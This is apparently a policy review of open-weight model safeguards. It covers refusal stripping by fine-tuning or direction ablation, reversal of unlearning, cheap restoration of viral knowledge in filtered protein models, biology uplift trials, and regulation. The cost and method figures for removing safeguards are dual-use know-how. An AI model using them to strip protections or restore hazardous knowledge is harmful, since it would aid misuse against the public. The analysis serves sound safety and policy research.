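Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied how the danger hidden by safeguards changes as models get larger. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its accuracy $A$ on WMDP-Bio by its compliance $C$, the share of harmful biology requests that it answers. The safety gap is the difference between a model stripped of its safeguards and the released version:

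$$\text{Safety gap}=A_{\text{stripped}}\,C_{\text{stripped}}-A_{\text{released}}\,C_{\text{released}}$$

They measured compliance on 283 questions about biological weapons, with a language model as the judge. They stripped the safeguards by fine-tuning or by ablating the refusal direction. Their harmful fine-tuning data contained just 51 requests with answers.

In the Llama-3 family, accuracy rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Stripping the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. Compliance was typically below 5% in the released models and up to 95% in the stripped ones. At 95% compliance, the smallest model would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.52 and the largest 0.81, while most of the released models were below 0.05. A developer who tested only the released versions would see almost no increase in danger with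 size. The Qwen-2.5 family showed the same pattern.

The smallest model probably got most of its 55% by guessing skillfully from the answer options, so the real increase with size is likely to be steeper than these products suggest. The measure could also be too high for every model, because it assumes that models answer dangerous questions as accurately as the harmless ones in WMDP.

Stripping a model by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, although its multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. Stripping by ablation had little effect on answer quality, so it probably gives a better idea of what a capable attacker would end up with.

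Dombrowski and colleagues did not test whether removing knowledge would keep accuracy low after an attack, because none of their models had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

### Tests of the 2026 releases

Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by late 2025. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded language model families released between January and October of that year. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tampering tests. Six of the ten described some selection of training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or unlearning, though developers may have used methods they did not report.

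Most public evidence on the leading Chinese releases of 2026 comes from outside testers who did not modify the weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, judged it probably the most capable open model at the time. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai reported no results for the model's safeguards. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines but did not test a version with the refusals removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

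CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused the practical task of developing an exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference between the two sets of results. The difference matters little for attackers who hold the weights, because they could very likely fine-tune away any refusals, as Hossain and colleagues did with the models in TamperBench.

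Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* four days before the weights were due. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. The assessment does not mention fine-tuning. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

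When a model refuses this little, an ordinary test gives a fair idea of what it can do without refusals. It doesn't show what the model could do after an attacker trains it to be better at the dangerous task, which OpenAI tested in the second half of its experiment. That training improved gpt-oss's hacking ability only a little, but the same may not hold for a different model or for biology.

In August, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Selected security partners got access to the model in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals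 Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Concordia AI and Z.ai then jointly wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which says developers should treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing weights. Its account of the GLM-5.3 release mentions evaluations by security partners but does not say whether anyone fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous. It is unclear whether any developer published a test like OpenAI's with a 2026 release.

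DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approval for releasing a model's weights, even if the company has already approved the model for its hosted service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model available and with leading closed models. OpenAI made the same kind of comparison for gpt-oss, so DeepSeek's policy could also allow risk to rise in small steps. Tse and colleagues recommend such comparisons too, but warn that small increases can add up and advise developers to review the cumulative trend.

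### How far open models trail closed ones

The baseline for these comparisons is rising quickly. Casper and colleagues' March 2026 review cited estimates that open models were 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. Later government tests mostly found gaps towards the lower end of that range or below it. The table combines results from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and CAISI's evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

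| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
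| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall capability (CAISI) | – | about 8 |

UK AISI earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for open models released between January and September 2025. It says its newer figures probably understate the open models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to bring them out fully.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best closed models. In the simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

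UK AISI says its results should not be extended to other fields, and biology matters most for claims of removal. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology. If open models trail closed ones by at most 12 months in biology as well, the best open models had reached a similar level by July 2026. A new model at that level could then pass a comparison with existing open models, even though OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on gpt-oss being below High.

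### Modified models that people share

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They cite searches for "uncensored" and "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Not everyone who shares such models wants to cause harm. Perplexity, an AI search company, for example, published an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek R1 under its own name.

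Once someone shares a stripped model, others can use it without knowing how to make one, but the largest models are still hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and holding them would require at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

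The clearest documented misuse involves images. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have also found text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Both kinds of misuse are hard to compare with biological weapons, because an abusive image is harmful as soon as it is made, while someone who gets instructions from a text model would still have to carry them out.

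The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot benchmark of models with their safeguards still in place, in which almost a third of responses would have given meaningful help to someone preparing a terrorist attack. This shows that existing safeguards are weak, but it does not measure how much more dangerous modified versions are or how many people use them.

The thousands of uncensored models show that people readily strip refusals, but they also provide little evidence about whether removed knowledge stays removed. Developers of the most popular models rarely report unlearning, so there may be little removed knowledge in those models to restore. If few people share models with restored knowledge, that could be because few have had a reason to make them.

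Counts of public models cannot show how many people modify models in private. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own machine does not have to upload the result or tell anyone, and a person planning serious harm has good reason not to. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this ordinary use was also hard to track.

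Developers can put identifying marks in a model's weights or outputs, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that common changes such as quantization, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can make output watermarks undetectable. Other methods trace a modified model to its original by comparing their weights, which requires a copy of both. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for abuse of similar models that companies host themselves. This could reveal what kinds of misuse to expect, but not how often they happen on private machines.

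## Does removal matter when the literature is public?

Most of the hazardous knowledge that developers remove from models is public. The biology forget set of the WMDP benchmark consists of published papers, and a data filter can only leave out documents that the developer was able to collect. An attacker who holds the weights can collect the same documents and fine-tune the model on them, or paste the relevant one into the prompt. A model with a search tool can also find the paper itself. If these methods work well, removal barely hinders the attacker, even though the developer has spent money on it and the model has lost some useful knowledge of biology.

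### Reading the answer from the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest version of this attack. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the forget set. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, but hard for a non-expert without it and trivial with it. Each model answered the questions both from memory ("closed-book") and with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book").

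The models pretrained on filtered data had never learned the subject, but they did well on the open-book version because they could read the supplied text. Models protected with representation rerouting often failed even when given the answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts, no defence worked, including filtering and rerouting together. Casper and colleagues describe tamper-resistant protection against this kind of attack as an unaddressed problem.

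The open-book test is easy by design. If a non-expert with the abstract finds the question trivial, a model that answers it shows only reading comprehension. Someone planning serious harm would face harder problems, such as finding which of several thousand papers matters, or working out why a published experiment failed when they tried it. The test doesn't measure the first of these, because it always includes the right passage.

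O'Brien and colleagues defend their work with the related argument that when a search tool can find the answer, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. This is true of the questions in their test, but as a general reply it assumes that people can use the literature about as well as a model can, and trials with people suggest they cannot.

### Finding and using the right texts

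In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 biology novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others also had several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5.

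On questions about solving problems in virology experiments, the internet-only novices scored 5.1%, despite having the public literature and plenty of time. Experts with the same kind of access, who could use anything except language models and colleagues, scored 22.2% in 15 to 30 minutes per question. Public knowledge is evidently not equally available to everyone, and a model that supplies it in usable form can help a novice a lot.

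This gives some support to the idea that a model that knows a field would also search it better than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues find the idea intuitive, since human experts are better at finding answers online, but they know of no direct test in large models. The comparison with people is imperfect, because the experts may have answered partly from memory. A proper test would give the same search tool to two capable models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, and set them problems that require several papers. The models O'Brien and colleagues published are poorly suited to this test, because they weren't trained to follow instructions and can't work as agents.

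The trial also does not show how much a filtered model would help a novice. All the models in it had whatever biology their developers had let them learn, so the gain combines stored knowledge with general skills that filtering does not remove. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants what had helped most, 35% chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. A filtered model could still explain a paper that someone gave it. To measure how much it would help, we would need a trial with three groups, one using the internet alone, one using the internet with a filtered model, and one using the internet with an unfiltered model.

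One task in the study, a long virology problem, comes close to the situation in the objection because Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key paper. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which the researchers treat as no difference. They suggest that supplying the paper left participants to interpret the literature instead of searching for it. If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding the right material or already knowing it, and removal would take away part of that value. But this was a single task, the researchers had accidentally left out a required part of its instructions, and some models refused to help.

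An attacker who wants to fine-tune a model also has to choose and prepare the training texts, and O'Brien and colleagues expect this step to be the main obstacle. But they say nobody has a good understanding of how the effort of building such a collection relates to the damage an attacker can do with it.

A few signs suggest that selecting the right texts has some value to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the documents the filter had removed, as a precaution. The documents came from openly available training data, so withholding them only makes sense if a ready-made collection would save an attacker work. Wallace and colleagues, who fine-tuned gpt-oss for OpenAI, note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. We can't tell from either fact how much less effective an attack would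 be if a non-specialist picked the texts. Testing this with harmless proxy material would be fairly inexpensive.

### Laboratory skill

Another reply is that papers leave out much of what a laboratory worker needs to know, such as how to keep a sample uncontaminated and what healthy cells look like. Scientists call this tacit knowledge, and people usually learn it by watching and practising.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them protocols. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only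 the internet and half to use leading language models as well, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone did, and four of the 77 with models. The table compares these results with those from Zhang and colleagues. The first three rows are average scores, and the last two are the share of people who succeeded.

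| Task | Internet only (%) | Internet and models (%) | Experts without models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human pathogen questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Long virology problem, key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3 | 68.8 | – |
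| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6 | 5.2 | – |

Models may still have helped people in the laboratory trial, because so few participants finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

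What participants did and reported is consistent with hands-on skill being the difficulty. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the comparison. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them.

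However, tacit skill is a weak argument for removal. If novices fail mainly for lack of practice, a model's knowledge adds little danger, so removing it does little for safety. That would be a reason to worry less about open models in general, whether or not their developers removed anything. The barrier also varied by task. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

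The trial made some things easier than they would be in reality. Participants had a working, stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

Planning may depend less on manual skill. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested this for Amazon with an unreleased model. Their 527 participants wrote plans for fictional attacks of four kinds. The 139 who worked on the biological scenario had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Experts graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model.

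Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. Of the four kinds of attack, only the radiological one showed a gain that met their standard, which was demanding. A gain had to be statistically significant, equal at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. No one carried out any of the plans, so the grades are only experts' guesses about what would have worked.

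Earlier, smaller trials also disagreed. According to Gupta and colleagues, a RAND study with models from summer 2023 found no significant difference between teams with and without a model. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's internal trials found notable uplift, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Models have improved since these trials. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for 13 open models on a newer release of the human pathogen test, against an expert reference of 31%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone averaged 41.1%. The questions may differ between the two versions, but people can probably now download models that know more about the subject than the ones those novices used. It is less clear that this would change the laboratory result, because the models of mid-2025 already did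 well on biology tests and that did not carry over to laboratory work.

### Sequence models trained without viruses

The objection is strongest where the removed data is both public and neatly labelled, as it is for biological sequence models. These models learn from strings of DNA letters, or of the amino acids that make up proteins, much as a language model learns from text. Scientists use them to predict things like how a mutation will affect a protein. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

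*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of such filters. It compares protein models trained with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and barely changed it on other proteins. Most of that loss came from a single family of viruses.

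The filter had a larger effect on larger models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for the filtered ones. This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that increasing a model's size does not by itself restore what the filter removed.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins undid nearly all of the effect of filtering. For the largest model, matching the unfiltered model's general prediction of viral sequences took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The model with 3 billion parameters needed roughly three to six times as much computation as the one with 650 million. If the cost kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost at most about $8,000.

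Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding the data out of those figures, which they consider reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are public. They trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original models of this type, so the exact numbers are uncertain. They also note that their tests measure predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

An attacker may not need all the missing data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses but held back one species. The study then measured the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts a sequence) on that species. Within 50 fine-tuning steps, or about 43 minutes on one processor, this perplexity fell to the level of harmless sequences from the model's original training data.

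Maiwald and colleagues found less of this spillover. When they filtered out only some families of viruses, the model got worse mostly at those families, even though it had still trained on others. The two findings are compatible because the held-back species shared a genus with species in the fine-tuning data, while separate families are much more distantly related. A filter that removes one species but keeps its close relatives would therefore give little protection.

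Data that a filter allows can also restore part of an ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins only. This closed the gap to the unfiltered model, measured before that model had any fine-tuning, by 63% on one set of viral measurements and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered model stayed behind.

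Leaving viruses out of the training data may not remove all knowledge of them. In *ViroBench* (2026), a genome model with 7 billion parameters and no viral sequences in its training data was still competitive at classifying viruses by type and host. The paper suggests that the model had learned from viral remnants in the genomes of other organisms. But classifying viruses is not a very demanding test, since a standard tool that only looks for similar sequences beat some of the models.

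These results help explain what protects a filtered language model. Filtered protein models and filtered language models both lack the hazardous material, and attacking either takes little computation. But databases label each protein sequence with the virus it belongs to, whereas someone has to recognise which papers about a field of biology matter. If the protection comes mainly from the work of selecting those papers, it will weaken once anyone publishes a good collection or models become good at assembling one.

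### Who would have to work harder

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes novices, experts in neighbouring fields, and experts in the field itself. Removal would affect each group differently.

In theory, removal would hinder novices most. They gained a lot from models in the computer-based trial, and they are the least likely to know which papers to give a model that lacks the knowledge. Some would also struggle to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. But one skilled person can do that and share the resulting model, just as people already share thousands of models without refusals.

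Novices can also pick a different model. Reflection AI filtered personal data and sexual content out of Beam's training data, but says filters tailored to individual harms will come later. Beam got the highest score of the 13 models on the human pathogen test. While models like this are available, removing the same knowledge from one developer's model makes little difference to what a novice can get. That would change only if most developers of capable open models removed it too, and if the earlier models fell so far behind that people stopped wanting copies of them.

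Skilled individuals from neighbouring fields are probably the most important group, and we know the least about them. The review expects them to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist or a laboratory technician may already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, so the missing knowledge could be what holds them back. But they can also find and read papers, and a model that lacks the knowledge could still help them understand what they find. Removal might delay them by days or by months. We can't tell which from the three recent trials, because all of them recruited novices. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

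Removal would make little difference to experts in the field itself. According to the review, models are likely to give them speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than new basic competence. These experts already know the literature and can give the model the right paper when necessary.

Removal would not stop a well-funded group either. Wallace and colleagues assumed a computing budget of a million dollars, and a group with that much money could pay specialists for a collection comparable to WMDP's, though specialists may be less willing to work on material that is actually dangerous. Recruiting them would also mean that more people knew about the plan, and any of them could report it.

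## Which safeguards remain after the weights are published

Removing knowledge would probably hinder novices more than experts or well-funded groups. A developer might still want to do it, because most other safeguards stop working once the weights are public. The argument for relying on removal runs roughly as follows:

1. External controls, such as filters and monitoring, vanish when someone downloads the weights.
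2. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a weight holder can undo it cheaply.
3. Only what developers build into the weights travels with them.
4. Unlearning and tamper-resistant training build protection into the weights.

The conclusion is that these two methods are the only safeguards a developer can apply before release that could persist afterwards.

Hossain and colleagues sort defences against tampering by when they act: before release, during someone else's fine-tuning, or after it. The last two kinds need a provider who controls the fine-tuning, so only the defences applied before release can make a published model more resistant to tampering. These "alignment-stage" defences include unlearning and simulated attacks. Hossain and colleagues also recognise a model's ignorance of a subject as a safeguard.

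Dombrowski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by dividing safeguards into four kinds: limiting what a model can do, training it to behave well, controlling it with outside tools, and restricting who gets access. Once the weights are published, developers can no longer restrict access or enforce outside control. Dombrowski and colleagues count both data filtering and unlearning as ways of limiting what a model can do.

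In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the United States develop guardrails that users cannot easily strip out and methods for removing dangerous capabilities. American developers would then spread these safeguards through their own open models, and the government would share them with China.

### How well the premises hold

A determined attacker who holds the weights can run the model without external controls, but other people may keep them. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that filters released alongside a model can still prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build into their products. A company that hosts someone else's open model can also filter requests and keep logs.

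The premise about refusal training is the best supported of the four, given how easily fine-tuning and direction ablation remove refusals.

Only safeguards built into the weights are present in every published copy, but a safeguard must also be hard to reverse. Refusal training is built into the weights, and it protects very little. Unlearning and tamper-resistant training are built in too, but that alone is no reason to think they are hard to reverse.

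Most existing knowledge-removal methods do not persist once attackers have the weights, though research might produce some that do. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers might do better by running tamper-resistance training for much longer, or during pretraining. They also say that methods applied after pretraining may face fundamental limits.

More than one method builds protection into the weights, so none of them is the only safeguard that remains after publication. Pretraining data filtering determines what the weights contain, and it has withstood fine-tuning better than the other methods in direct comparisons. Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one also changes what the published weights contain.

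Casper and colleagues discuss another possibility, teaching a model false beliefs about hazardous procedures. So far these beliefs do not generalise reliably and can disturb related knowledge. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment that instead added documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, which reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. That experiment tested default behaviour, so it is not evidence that the effect would survive an attacker.

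Developers have to filter data before training, but they can unlearn a subject afterwards. Counting filtering as a kind of removal would make the conclusion defensible, but it would hide this practical difference. A developer who accepted the original argument as stated might skip filtering and plan to unlearn later, although present evidence favors filtering.

The table compares the main safeguards.

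| Safeguard | After an ordinary download | After deliberate tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Work only if the user runs them | Gone |
| Monitoring and account closure | Gone, unless a company hosts the model | Gone |
| Refusal training | Works | Mostly gone, at very little cost |
| Unlearning | Works, with some damage to related knowledge | Mostly reversed, often within dozens of steps |
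| Tamper-resistant training | Works, often with a large loss of general ability | Slows some attacks and fails against others |
| Pretraining data filtering | Works | Has held up best, but an attacker can teach the subject or supply it in the prompt |
| Licence terms | Still apply | Bind only people whom the developer can identify and sue |

### Staged, partial and withheld releases

The argument is based on the assumption that the developer will publish the full weights immediately. The developer could instead publish them later, publish only part of the model, or keep it closed.

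In a staged release, the developer gives access to a small group and then to more people before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that this gives the developer time to notice unexpected uses and to improve the safeguards or change the plan. One possible stage is a fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using such a service as a trial would usually accept all kinds of training data to see realistic misuse, so malicious customers would have little reason to disguise their data.

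If no misuse appears during the trial stage of a staged release, that is weak evidence that publishing the weights will be safe, because a malicious customer who knows the weights are coming can wait for them. A more dependable benefit is the extra time for testing, as in Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation of the ten popular language model families they checked.

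Split deployment keeps some of a model's layers on the developer's server. The user's machine runs the rest and exchanges activations with the server, so the developer can still refuse service. An attacker can try to reconstruct the private layers or train a replacement for them. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions, but that researchers do not yet know how the difficulty grows with the model's size or the share of it that stays hidden.

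Split deployment is also slow, because generating each token requires a new exchange with the server. If each exchange added 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 50 seconds longer.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure hardware. It requires specialised equipment that smaller developers may not be able to afford, and Casper and colleagues think it could help only in niche applications.

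Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model and be the only one able to encrypt inputs for it, so every request would have to go through the developer. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which is more than 25,000 times too many.

Users cannot run the whole model independently under split deployment, hardware locking or encryption, so Casper and colleagues treat these as possible steps towards an open release. The protection ends when the developer publishes the ordinary weights.

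The UK AI Security Institute says that keeping a high-risk model closed is a strong defence against many of the risks. This works only if nobody steals or leaks the weights, and it does not stop another developer from publishing a comparable model. If a developer discovers a problem after publication, it can slow the spread by no longer offering downloads, and it can release a safer replacement that people may prefer. Neither step affects copies that an attacker already has.

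### Measures outside the model

Sites that host models can refuse or remove dangerous ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment and enforcing the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. MacCarthy argues that people who want a banned model would have to download it from a hosting site or run it on a cloud company's servers.

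This is only partly right, because anyone with a copy can pass it on directly, and many useful models run on a personal computer. The ban would work better for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because most people would have to rent machines to run them. But they could rent from foreign providers, which MacCarthy accepts American law does not easily reach. He proposes cooperation with other governments, above all China's.

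Hosting sites also have trouble finding the models they want to remove. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of new models may arrive in a day, and that attacking each one to see what it can do takes a lot of computation. Tracing every model on Hugging Face to its original would take millions of comparisons with current methods, which also cannot handle merged models. Someone could restore the removed knowledge to a model, merge that model with another and upload the result under a new name, and the site might never detect it.

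Screening of DNA orders does not depend on which model an attacker used. A company that makes DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, which could stop someone who has already got past every safeguard in a model. But attackers will look for suppliers that do not screen, so screening works well only if nearly all suppliers do it. It also does not protect against hacking or against biological materials obtained in other ways.

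Governments can act more quickly against hosted models than against published ones. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer cannot switch off a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

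A US law requiring a licence to publish weights could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### The value of openness and the cost of weak safeguards

Restricting open models makes safety research harder. Qi and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of TAR and RepNoise because the developers had published their models, and the tests that restored the knowledge missing from RMU models relied on access to the weights. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Open models also increase competition and let businesses keep private data on their own machines. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos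 and Reddel (2025) accept that current governance is not equipped for the risks of these models but reject a simple choice between open and closed.

Safeguards in open models can be worth requiring even though some users will remove them, as MacCarthy argues in reply to people who call such requirements pointless. Most users never tamper with a model, and those who would misuse it on impulse may not bother to learn how to remove its safeguards. MacCarthy also argues that people can strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on their outputs. This comparison is weak, since a provider can watch for such attempts and close the account.

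The greater danger is that a weak safeguard will influence the decision to publish. Suppose a developer would normally keep a model closed because of its knowledge of biology, but publishes it after unlearning lowers its WMDP-Bio score to chance. If ten harmless texts can restore the knowledge, the safeguard has made the world less safe by justifying the release. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests gives developers an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

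The same problem could affect proposals to reward safer open models. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. If either scheme based its safety standard on a model's default behaviour, developers could qualify by suppressing knowledge rather than removing it. To prevent this, the standard would have to include tests that attack the weights.

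Outsiders cannot easily check what a developer filtered out of the training data. A cryptographic "proof of training" could in principle let a developer show that it excluded certain data, but Casper and colleagues say that producing one currently takes too much computation for training runs with trillions of tokens and billions of parameters.

Weak safeguards also harm ordinary users more than attackers. An attacker can undo unlearning, but a student using the published model may find that it can no longer answer introductory virology questions. TAR reduced the model's general capabilities, and SpecDef blocked harmless fine-tuning too. Filtering did much less damage. A developer should therefore have to show that a safeguard hinders attackers enough to justify what ordinary users lose.

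### What current rules ask of developers

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements unless they have systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

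Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which deals with tampering in several places:

- Developers must consider how easily an adversary could remove a model's guardrails.
- When they test what a model can do, they must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it, and the code names fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's abilities.
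- Safeguards must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to release the model.
- Where a decision to release depends on a safeguard, developers must test that safeguard under such pressure.

For an open-weight model, this comes close to requiring a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The code does not specify how many steps or how large a budget a safeguard must withstand, so the standard depends largely on which attackers the developer considers relevant. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data and initially holding back the weights, but not unlearning or tamper-resistant training. If the risk is unacceptable, the options include withdrawing or recalling the model. Recall does not work for open models, so protection depends almost entirely on the assessment before release.

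The code also allows a developer to skip independent outside testing if its model is no more capable or risky than a suitable reference model. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code was published, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. An older open model could therefore serve as the reference for a new one.

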